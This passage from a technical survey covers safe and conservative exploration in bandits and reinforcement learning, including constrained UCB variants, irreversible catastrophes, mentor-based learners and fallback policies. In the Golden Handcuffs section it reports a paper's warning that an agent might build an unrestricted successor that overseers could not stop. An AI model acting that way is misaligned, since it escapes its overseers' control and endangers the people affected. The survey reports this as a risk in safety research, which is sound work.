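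The bound does not depend on n, but this is of limited use because the bound can be very large. The constants in the proof allow about 130 million default plays with four features, weight and feature vectors of length at most 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1, δ = 0.001, a slack of 10%, and a default that always earns 0.5 with a gap of 0.1. The bound also depends on the default's worst context, however rare. If the default earned only 0.01 from one visitor in a million, the formula would give a penalty about 70 times as large, although the budget would grow at almost the same rate.

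Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 actions with four features each, using the tenth-best action as the default, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. CLUCB never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, while linear UCB broke it in a large share of them, especially when the slack was small. CLUCB's regret was also lower at first, because the tenth-best of 100 actions is better than most actions an unconstrained learner tries. Linear UCB then did better, and CLUCB's regret per round slowly approached linear UCB's.

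If the company doesn't know the default's rewards, the learner can estimate them from the same θ. The penalty then has α²r² in the denominator and no longer shrinks as the gap between the default and the best action grows.

### Counting the rewards already received

In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon and colleagues asked why conservative algorithms rely on the default for so long. They simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true means for checking the constraint, but not for choosing an arm. Its regret nearly matched that of plain UCB, so most of the extra regret comes from the learner's uncertainty about whether it is meeting the constraint, and little comes from the constraint itself.

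Their algorithm, CLUCB2, reduces this uncertainty by using the rewards it has actually received. (Kazerouni and colleagues use the same name for their version with an unknown default.) Each reward differs from its mean by an amount that averages zero, whatever the learner did before. The total reward from m exploratory plays is therefore within a multiple of √m of the total of the means, with high probability. CLUCB2 subtracts this margin from the total reward and needs a confidence bound only for the next action.

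The margin is smaller because it applies to the total, not to each arm. If a learner plays each of four arms m/4 times and subtracts a separate margin for each, the four margins add up to a multiple of 4 × √(m/4), or 2√m, which is twice the single margin on the total. In the linear model, the margin is smaller by a factor of about √d.

When the optimistic action fails the check, CLUCB plays the default. Wu and colleagues had suggested playing the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, but the learner often knows that arm well already. CLUCB2 instead plays the action with the highest upper confidence bound among those that pass the check, provided that bound is above the default's reward. It can therefore learn something in rounds where CLUCB would have played the default.

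Garcelon and colleagues could not prove that these changes improve the order of the regret, only its constants. Their evidence is experimental:

- **Ten arms with rewards of 0 or 1.** With a slack of 5% and a million rounds, the new margin alone reduced regret by 43% compared with Conservative UCB, the new choice of action alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. These figures come from whichever of 70 random problems showed the smallest advantage.
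- **Thirty actions with 100 features.** Regret fell by 38% compared with CLUCB, again in the least favourable of 70 problems. Here nearly all of the improvement came from the choice of action.
- **Joke ratings from the Jester dataset.** The learner had to find out which of 40 jokes a new user liked, with a slack of 1%. CLUCB2 had less than half of CLUCB's regret.

In tests of the relaxed constraint, which applies only at checkpoints, regret came closer to that of an unconstrained learner as the checkpoints were spaced further apart. It remained higher even with a single checkpoint at the end, because the constrained learner still avoided some actions to be sure of passing.

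All three experiments, and Kazerouni and colleagues' simulations, kept the same set of actions with the same features in every round, so they did not test the proofs' guarantees for changing contexts.

### Rewards that are not linear

The effect of a picture on a visitor is unlikely to be a weighted sum of features. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, allow any cost function that the learner's prediction method can represent, including one given by a neural network. They work with costs between 0 and 1 and require that

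total expected cost ≤ (1 + α) × (the default's total expected cost)

after every round. For a default with a mean reward of 0.5, this is the same as the constraint on rewards, since the mean cost is also 0.5. For a page on which 90% of visitors click, a slack of 10% permits a loss of 0.09 a round if the company counts clicks, but only 0.01 if it counts visitors who don't click. The better the default, the stricter the version in costs.

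Reliable confidence intervals are hard to obtain for a neural network, so Deb and colleagues' first algorithm, C-SquareCB, explores without them. It predicts the cost of each of the K actions and gives every action except the apparent best a probability of

1 / (K + γ × (its predicted cost − the lowest predicted cost)).

The action with the lowest predicted loss gets the remaining probability. With γ = 100 and five actions whose predicted losses are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the probabilities are 81%, 7%, 4%, 4% and 4%. A larger γ reduces exploration.

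C-SquareCB draws an action in this way and then decides whether it can afford to play it. It adds up the predicted costs of its exploratory rounds, the predicted cost of the new action and the default's known costs for the other rounds. Then it adds a safety margin of

16√(m × (R + ln(4/δ))),

where m is the number of exploratory rounds so far and R limits how much worse its predictions have been than the best available cost function's. If the result is within the limit, it plays the action. Otherwise it plays the default.

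The published margin is very large. Suppose δ is 5%, R is 1 (its smallest permitted value), the default always has a loss of 1 and every alternative has a loss of 0. Even in this ideal case, with a slack of 10%, the learner could try alternatives only about 44 times in the first 2,000 rounds.

For a suitable neural network, R grows only as log n, and Deb and colleagues prove a regret of order

√(Kn log n) + K log n / (αy(αy + Δ)),

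where y is the default's lowest cost and Δ its smallest gap. Unlike CLUCB's, this safety penalty does grow with the horizon, but slowly. A second algorithm, C-FastCB, replaces n under the square root with the total cost of the best policy, at the price of another logarithm. This helps when good choices cost almost nothing. If the best action costs 0.01 in each of 5,000 rounds, the total is 50, and its square root is about 7 instead of 71.

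The neural results also require that no two rounds have the same features. A shop that knows only a visitor's country and device would soon break this condition.

Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on six classification datasets over 5,000 rounds. Each action was a guess at an item's class, with a loss of 0.01 if right and 1 if wrong. Both algorithms had lower regret than a linear conservative algorithm on every dataset. They also satisfied the constraint, while the same algorithms without the check sometimes violated it.

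But the default in these tests always guessed the same class. If all classes are equally common, random guessing does no worse than this default on average, so the constraint hardly limits exploration. Deb and colleagues also chose settings such as γ by trying several values, which a company with one live website can't do without experimenting on its visitors.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits*, by Deb and colleagues, gives some idea of how much regret a safety constraint adds when learners see only preferences between two items. In one simulation, the conservative algorithm had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart, and always choosing the default item had 3.5 times the regret of the conservative algorithm. In another, the unconstrained learner was below the required level for about the first 190 rounds. The conservative version had 2.69 times as much regret but never fell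 behind the default, so it used none of the loss that the constraint permits.

### If tastes change

All these methods let the visitors change from round to round but assume that a given visitor would always respond to the same action in the same way. If tastes change, no single θ describes all the rounds, and CLUCB's safety guarantee no longer holds. C-SquareCB has the same weakness because it relies on a fixed cost function.

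CLUCB2's check is more robust. Actual rewards still differ from their current means by amounts that average to zero, so the learner's estimate of its past total remains valid. Only the estimate for the next action can be wrong, and because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can fall at most 1 below the requirement. A learner that counted the next action's reward as zero would avoid this shortfall.

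This argument shows that the constraint still holds, but not that regret stays low, since the learner may keep choosing an action that used to be good. It also requires the company to know what the default would earn now, which old records may no longer show.

### When actions change the state

Reinforcement learning deals with problems where an action affects later rounds, as when a shop sells out today and has nothing to sell tomorrow. These problems are usually modelled as a Markov decision process. In each step, the learner observes a state, such as the stock level, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that chooses an action for each state.

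Garcelon and colleagues warn in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that playing the default may not rebuild the budget when actions have lasting effects. Suppose a shop's default ordering policy normally earns 0.5 a month and the slack is 10%. The learner tries another policy and runs out of stock. It returns to the default, but the shop earns nothing for the two months it takes to refill the shelves. The required total still rises by 0.45 a month, so the budget falls by 0.9. Each normal month after that adds back only 0.05, so recovering the loss takes another 18 months.

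The learner must therefore consider what state a trial might leave behind as well as what it might earn. A company could try to write this into the constraint in several ways, and Garcelon and colleagues find problems with the obvious ones:

- **Long-run averages.** The constraint could compare the average reward each policy would earn if it ran forever. But a policy with an excellent long-run average may earn very little in its first months.
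- **Actual rewards.** As in bandits, even the optimal policy can fail this test through bad luck. It might order extra stock just before a month with no customers and so earn less than the default would have.
- **The average over all possible runs.** The learner could estimate this only by simulating its own behaviour in a model of the environment, and small errors in the model would add up over a long run.

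Their own constraint, mentioned earlier, takes the policies that the learner has actually used as given and averages only over the luck in rewards and states:

E[total reward | the policies used so far] ≥ (1 − α) × E[total reward | the default from the start].

Both sides start from the same initial state. If an early policy emptied the shelves, the left side includes the effect on every later month.

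### Twelve months to be sure

To check this condition, the learner needs a policy's expected total reward over a limited number of steps, T. Let g be the policy's long-run average reward per step and h its span, the largest difference in long-run total reward between any two starting states. The expected total over T steps lies between gT − h and gT + h.

Garcelon and colleagues tested their method on a shop that can hold six items and whose default policy restocks to four. In the long run the default earns an average of g = 0.565 a month, but a bad starting state could reduce its total earnings by up to h = 0.651. With a slack of 10%, the default earns 0.0565 a month more than required in the long run, so the learner can be sure that the default has added to the budget only after 12 months.

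The CUCRL2 algorithm extends UCRL2, a standard method. It divides time into episodes and begins each one by computing the policy that would be best if the environment were as favourable as the data allow. Then it calculates the lowest total reward that this policy and all the earlier ones could plausibly have earned. If that total meets the requirement, it uses the new policy for the whole episode; otherwise, it uses the default. To limit the risk in advance, it lets each episode run at most one step longer than the one before.

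(The published check contains a slip. It compares past episodes with the default's full reward instead of a fraction 1 − α of it, so that playing the default could never build a budget. The proof uses the correct version.)

CUCRL2's regret is of order √n, the same as UCRL2's, but safety accounts for more of it than in bandits. In bandits, the number of default plays is bounded or grows as log n, so their share of the regret shrinks over time. In CUCRL2's bound, the number of default steps also grows as √n, partly because each change of policy can lose up to a span of reward and the number of episodes grows as √n. Safety may therefore account for a large share of the regret however long the learner runs, and a smaller slack increases that share.

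The bound also contains the longest time that any policy, however bad, would take on average to get from one state to another. UCRL2's bound uses the fastest policy's time instead. The two differ because CUCRL2 has to compute how badly each past policy might have done, and Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this. The longest time is finite only if every policy eventually reaches every state, so the bound doesn't cover problems where mistakes can be irreversible. Their own test problem fails this condition, because a shop that never orders anything stays empty forever.

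In that test, CUCRL2 still met the constraint in all of the first 15,000 steps at every slack value tried, while UCRL2 often broke it when the slack was small. CUCRL2 followed the default at first, then alternated between the default and new policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. The tested version of CUCRL2 re-evaluated past policies with new data, which improves the check but isn't covered by the regret proof. Each step represents a month, so the full run of 70,000 steps covers almost 6,000 years.

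The problem is much easier if every episode has a fixed length and begins in the same state. A bad episode then does no damage to the next, and each default episode adds a known amount to the budget. Garcelon and colleagues show that the number of default episodes grows only as log n in this case.

### How much budget is enough

Yang and colleagues treat bandits and restarting problems together. Their argument for ordinary bandits, described earlier, works for any algorithm whose unconstrained regret after m episodes is about C√m. If V₀ is the default's expected reward per episode and Δ₀ is its gap, a budget of C²/(4(αV₀ + Δ₀)) is enough for the algorithm to explore freely from then on.

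To show that a budget of this order is also necessary, they take any algorithm that satisfies the constraint and look only at the episodes in which it does not play the default. In those episodes it is an ordinary learner, so it can't escape the lower bound on ordinary regret. If that bound is C√m, there is some problem on which the learner falls behind by about the amount above, and only default plays can cover the deficit. Each default play adds αV₀ to the budget and Δ₀ to the regret, so the extra regret is of order

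C²Δ₀ / (αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)).

This turns any known lower bound on ordinary regret into one for conservative learning, without having to construct a new set of hard problems for each setting. The table gives C², omitting constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and d the number of features.

| Setting | C² in the lower bound | C² in the upper bound |
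|---|---|---|
| Bandit with A arms | A | A |
| Linear bandit | d² | d² |
| Restarting problem with separate states | H³SA | H³SA |
| Restarting problem with linear structure | d²H³ | d³H⁴ |

The second row matches the penalty for CLUCB, so no algorithm can improve on its order in the worst case. The third row improves on the result of Garcelon and colleagues for restarting problems, whose penalty is larger by a factor of SH², or 700 with seven stock levels and ten-step episodes. In the last row the upper and lower bounds don't match, but neither do those for the underlying unconstrained algorithm.

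The framework assumes that the default policy earns the same known expected reward in every episode and that nothing carries over from one episode to the next. It therefore doesn't show how much regret safety must add in a shop that runs continuously without resetting.

### Arbitrary rewards and newer methods

Several papers from 2026 relax other assumptions. Hu and colleagues use one algorithm to handle both random and arbitrary rewards when the learner chooses several arms at once and sees each chosen arm's reward. Their limit on the loss relative to the default, described earlier, holds only if the default is a fixed distribution that covers every arm. They warn that adding a conservative check to an existing algorithm does not necessarily preserve the check's guarantee, since that guarantee may depend on a different constraint or kind of feedback.

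*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) considers Markov decision processes with arbitrary rewards and random costs. In each episode, its method randomly chooses between the default policy and a candidate policy to explore. It keeps the same candidate, and the same probability of choosing it, until that candidate is run. This probability has a minimum, which ensures that every candidate is eventually run. If the probability were 10%, the default would run for an average of nine episodes before each trial.

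In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the learner starts from a prior policy that it can rely on for safety. As in the analysis of CLUCB, the proof splits regret into the loss from relying on this policy and the loss from learning. The result assumes that the learner's model of the environment is well calibrated, meaning that its margins of error contain the true values. If they don't, the learner may classify a dangerous policy as safe and discover the mistake only by trying it.

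## What if one mistake cannot be undone?

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that a learner can recover from a bad trial. A shop that runs out of stock can refill its shelves, and a company can take down a page that earns nothing. If a single mistake can do permanent harm, neither a bound on regret relative to the best arm nor a limit on losses relative to the default gives much protection.

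Suppose a taxi company gives its driving software a reward of 1 for each safe trip and 0 for each trip with a fatal crash. Regret of order √n, normally a good result, allows about 100 fatal crashes in 10,000 trips, which leaves the average reward at 0.99. If the default is a driver who never crashes and the slack is 10%, the cumulative constraint allows 1,000 crashes over those trips, and a stage-wise constraint allows a 10% chance of a crash on every trip.

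A heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem. If a crash has a reward of −1 million, Exp3's regret bound for five arms and 10,000 rounds rises from about 400 to about 400 million, which still allows about 400 crashes.

### A shop that can close for good

The losses are larger still if a mistake affects every later round. Suppose a shop earns 0.5 a round under the default policy, and the learner can also try two new sales methods. One earns 0.6 a round. The other is illegal, and if the learner uses it even once, the shop loses its licence, closes permanently and never earns anything again. The learner doesn't know which method is which.

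Over 10,000 rounds, the best policy earns 6,000. A learner that picks one of the new methods at random in round 1 and sticks with it earns either 6,000 or nothing, so its regret averages 3,000. A learner that never tries either method earns 5,000, for a regret of 1,000. No learner can have lower regret on average over the two possibilities, because a first trial gives up a certain 0.5 a round for an even chance of 0.6 or 0, which averages only 0.3. Regret therefore grows by at least 0.1 a round, however long the learner runs.

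The cumulative constraint does not prevent the closure. With a slack of 10%, Conservative UCB tries a new method in round 10, after nine default plays. If the shop closes, the total reward stays at 4.5 permanently. That is exactly the amount required in round 10, but it is too low in every later round. The algorithm's check allowed only for the loss of one round's reward, not of all future rewards.

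In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call the simplest version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever, another to low rewards forever, and the learner can't tell them apart. Some papers avoid the problem by comparing the learner with other policies only in the states the learner has reached. By that measure, a learner that closes the shop in round 1 has a regret of just 0.6, because no policy can earn anything in a closed shop. Arora and colleagues found the same flaw in ordinary regret.

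To do better by a fairer measure, the learner needs some way to find out that an action is dangerous without taking it.

### Harmless tests and capped losses

An older model, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, lets the learner test an arm without using it. Each arm has an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 and a probability of causing a catastrophe, and an adversary can change both in every round. The user sets a risk tolerance τ, which is the probability of catastrophe that would just cancel out a reward of 1. The net payoff is then

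reward − (probability of catastrophe)/τ.

In each round, the learner picks an arm with Exp3 and then either tests it or uses it. A test reveals the arm's reward and risk, but it earns nothing and does no harm. Using the arm gives the net payoff but reveals nothing.

If τ is tiny, the net payoff can be hugely negative, which would make Exp3's bound useless. Exp3 therefore learns from losses capped at a number z. To make the cap safe, the learner tests risky arms more often, with a probability of at least

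(probability of catastrophe)/(zτ),

or 1 if this ratio is above 1. It therefore never uses an arm whose loss exceeds the cap.

The cap is n^(1/6), which is 10 for a million rounds. If τ is one in a million, the learner tests an arm with a risk of five in a million at least half the time, and always tests an arm with a risk of ten in a million or more. With high probability, the regret to the best single arm and the number of tests are both of order n^(5/6), whatever τ is. For a million rounds, this is about 100,000, ignoring constants.

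The model requires one arm that never carries risk, although the learner need not know which one. If every arm were risky, even the best arm could have a hugely negative total reward, and the proof would fail. The learner also needs advance estimates of how often it should test each arm. None of these estimates can be too low, and their sum can exceed the true sum by at most a constant factor. Making such estimates would take a lot of data on rare disasters.

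The tests must be harmless. For example, they could take place in a simulator, or people could judge a proposed action before the learner takes it. In the shop example, one such test would show which method is legal.

### Matching a mentor's chance of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a mentor instead of harmless tests. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all n rounds, while asking the mentor only a limited number of questions.

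The 2025 paper compares this chance with the mentor's in the same states:

multiplicative regret = average of [ln(mentor's chance of getting through) − ln(learner's chance)].

The usual target, regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds n, does not ensure safety here. If the mentor is perfectly safe, a multiplicative regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds is only 0.01 a round, but it allows the learner's chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake to be as low as e^(−100), practically zero. Even a constant regret of 1 guarantees a chance of only about 37%, while 0.1 guarantees about 90% and 0.01 about 99%. The total regret must therefore shrink to zero as n grows.

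The target is about how regret changes across separate runs with different horizons. Within a single run, regret to a perfectly safe mentor cannot fall from one round to the next. To meet the target, a learner that will run for a million rounds has to be more careful from the start than one that will run for 10,000.

Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The positive results therefore need further assumptions. One is "local generalization": an action the mentor takes in one state is almost as safe in a similar state. For example, a 3 mm spot and an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If d numbers describe each state, then under this assumption, using the mentor's action from a nearby state lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant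 c times the distance between the states.

The mentor's rule must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance". For classes like this one, the proof also requires some randomness in the states, so that an adversary can't place every obstacle at the edge of what the learner knows.

In each round, the learner then does the following:

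1. It predicts the mentor's action from a weighted list of rules that the mentor may be following.
2. It looks for an earlier state, at most a distance h away, in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action.
3. If there is no such state, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.
4. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor in any case and uses the answer to correct the weights.

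A wrong prediction can do only limited harm, because the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar state. It lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most ch. As the horizon grows, the number of wrong predictions may grow as n^(1/(2d+2)), up to a logarithm, but h shrinks as n^(−2/(2d+2)). The total harm is therefore of order n^(−1/(2d+2)), which goes to zero. (For multiplicative regret, the proof also assumes that no action is certain to cause a catastrophe.)

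The share of rounds in which the learner asks for help shrinks at the same rate. For a million rounds, the formula gives about 0.03 if d is 1, 0.1 if d is 2 and 0.53 if d is 10, so a learner with ten features would still ask in about half of all rounds. These figures leave out constants, and the bound on harm also contains a logarithm, which is about 14 for a million rounds.

### From survival to reward

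A learner that avoids catastrophe may still earn very little, so Plaut and colleagues also compare the total rewards of the learner and the mentor. Both start in the same state, but their later states depend on their own actions. If the mentor picks the legal sales method and the learner closes the shop in round 1, the learner's regret over 10,000 rounds is 6,000, whereas asking the mentor one question could have kept it at zero.

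The proof splits this regret into two parts. One part is what the learner loses by being in worse states than the mentor, and the other is what it loses by acting differently from the mentor in those states. One bad step can cost up to 1 in every later round, so the total is at most about n times the learner's regret for catastrophes. It is therefore of order

n × n^(−1/(2d+2)) = n^((2d+1)/(2d+2)),

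up to a logarithm. If the regret for catastrophes only stayed constant, this argument would give linear regret in reward.

Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first sublinear guarantee for problems with irreversible steps and infinitely many states. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. It also learns only by asking questions, though some initial data could greatly reduce the number it needs to ask.

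### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, do not assume that similar states carry similar risks. Their agent is a Bayesian learner that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. They want to protect it against traps and stop it from getting high rewards in new ways its designers did not intend.

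The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose.

The agent normally follows the plan with the highest expected discounted reward, on a scale where a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. Control passes to a mentor in two situations:

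- If the value of the best plan drops to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action.
- In step t, with probability t^(−1/3), the agent picks a mentor at random and gives it control for (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. The agent learns from these periods how well the mentor's methods work.

With L = 999, a 0.2% probability that all future rewards will be −999 is enough to lower the value to −1. The expected number of handovers for this reason has a limit that does not depend on how long the agent runs.

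The random handovers become rare only slowly. At step one million with γ = 0.99, the agent is in control for an average of 100 steps before each handover, which lasts about 230 steps, so the mentors are still in control about 70% of the time. At step one billion, their share is about 26%.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove regret of order n^(2/3+ε) relative to the best mentor, for any ε above zero. Regret here means the expected number of steps at which the agent's expected future reward is at least ε below the best mentor's. The constants are so large that, with L = 999, γ = 0.99, one mentor and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the paper's explicit bound on the squared shortfalls is no better than the trivial one until about 10^25 steps.

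The comparison also starts each mentor from the agent's own history. Once the shop has closed, no mentor can earn anything there, so an agent that closed it would match the best mentor from then on. The regret bound alone therefore gives no protection against traps. Plaut and colleagues criticise this way of measuring regret.

That protection comes from a separate safety theorem, which covers any event that a computer program can recognise from the history of actions, observations and rewards. If the shortest such program is k bits long and L is at least 2^(k + C), where C is an unspecified constant, the agent never triggers the event while it is in control before a mentor has triggered it.

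The proof uses an imaginary environment that behaves normally until the event first happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. Describing this change takes only slightly more than k bits, so the agent's prior gives the imaginary environment some weight. Past rewards can't rule it out, because the event has never happened. If L is large enough, even this small weight brings the value down to −1, and a mentor takes over.

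In the shop example, "using this sales method" is a simple event for each method. With a large enough L, the agent would leave the first use of each method to a mentor. It would use the legal method by itself only after mentors had used it many times.

A catastrophe that takes 30 bits to describe requires an L of at least a billion times 2^C, and each additional bit doubles that number. The theorem gives no useful protection against disasters with very long descriptions. The theorem also applies to good events, so the agent may be unable to achieve anything that its mentors can't. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this limitation and point out that no computer can run the agent exactly. A practical version would have to approximate it, and they have not yet tested one.

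### An option to do nothing

Giving every learner a human mentor may be impractical, and a learner may have to act before help arrives. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore lets the learner either abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or use an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The comparator makes the better choice for every input.

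They assume that the policy is useful on one familiar input and that its reward changes by at most a known amount, say 1, per unit of distance. These assumptions may not make exploration safe. Suppose that in each of 10,000 rounds the input is 10,000 units away from the familiar one. The policy might earn 1 on all of these inputs or −9,999 on all of them. Trying it once loses 9,999 if it is bad, and never trying it loses 10,000 if it is good, so regret is linear either way, as in the shop example.

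The algorithm therefore abstains on any input farther than about ln n from the familiar one. It divides the area within this limit into small cubes and treats each cube as a separate problem. In each cube, it uses the policy until the upper end of a confidence interval for the reward falls below zero, then abstains from then on.

Within the limit, the algorithm is as optimistic as UCB, because it uses the policy at least once in every new cube. For 10,000 rounds, ln n is about 9, so a single trial can lose about 9. The algorithm is suitable only if the user can bear such losses. Liaw and Plaut note that no error in their model is irreparable. For example, a loss of 10,000 cancels everything a learner could earn in 10,000 rounds, but only 1% of what it could earn in a million.

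If d numbers describe each input, regret is of order

n^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (ln n)^(d+1) + n × (share of inputs more than ln n away).

For any fixed distribution of inputs, this bound grows more slowly than n. But always abstaining has a regret of at most n, and even with d = 1 and constants ignored, the bound's first term alone is larger than n until about 25 million rounds. The proof also requires independent inputs and a known noise level.

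Liaw and Plaut contrast their approach with conservative bandits, which require a known limit on the loss from any one trial. If losses are unbounded, no budget can cover every possible trial.

### A cautious policy to fall back on

Many tasks can't just stop, so the fallback has to keep doing the job. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses as its fallback a cautious policy that engineers trained in a simulator or on old data. SOOPER measures harm separately from reward and keeps the expected total harm in every episode within a limit.

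Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum is below the limit, it takes the action; otherwise the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 10, SOOPER takes the action when the estimate is 14 and switches to the cautious policy when it is 16, ignoring the discount for later costs.

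SOOPER improves its own policy inside a learned model of the environment, where mistakes do no real harm. In the model, a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and SOOPER receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. SOOPER therefore learns to avoid triggering the cautious policy when it can safely earn more without it.

Regret is measured against the best policy that stays within the cost limit. Over N episodes, it grows as √N times a factor for how hard the environment is to model. The theory assumes a well-calibrated model, smooth dynamics, and an environment that resets before each episode.

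The experiments began with five simulated tasks, including walking robots and a race car. The cautious policies had been trained on versions of the tasks with different physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks and earned at least about as much reward as any of three competing methods that also met the limit.

In another navigation test, a fallback that simply braked the robot also kept costs within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly. Learners that started from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. So a working fallback policy can speed up learning as well as prevent harm. In a separate test, SOOPER started from three policies with different levels of caution and reached similar performance from each without exceeding the limit.

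The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and met the cost limit throughout, on average over five repetitions. It also safely improved on a policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

In these tests, the learner starts afresh in every episode, so no mistake is irreversible. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* leaves open how to learn safely in a single run without resets, and how to keep the learner out of particular dangerous states with high probability rather than limiting its expected cost.

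### If the mentor or fallback fails

A learner that only has to match its mentor may be as dangerous as the mentor. If the mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 99.99% in each round, its chance of avoiding it for 10,000 rounds is 37%. A learner with no multiplicative regret has about the same chance.

A mentor can also be safe but earn less than it could. Plaut and colleagues allow for this, but guarantee only that the learner does nearly as well as the mentor. They describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the learner's average reward approaches the best possible, even if the mentor's does not, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result requires a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the environment.

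The Golden Handcuffs agent gives its mentors control at random times, so an unsafe mentor can cause a disaster that the agent would have avoided. Even a safe mentor may take over in a situation that the agent has created and not know how to deal with it. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions. A mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

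Both mentor algorithms assume that the mentor always responds in time. A learner could abstain while it waits, but only if abstaining is safe. A car on a motorway can't stop steering, and a surgical robot can't abandon an operation halfway. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains on very unfamiliar inputs, so if doing nothing is dangerous there, it will do harm every time such an input occurs.

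SOOPER has a similar weakness if its cautious policy is unsafe. The proof assumes that, from every state, this policy's expected cost is no higher than the best permitted policy's, including states the cautious policy would never enter by itself. If the learner drives onto ice and the cautious policy has trained only on dry roads, switching to it may not prevent a crash.
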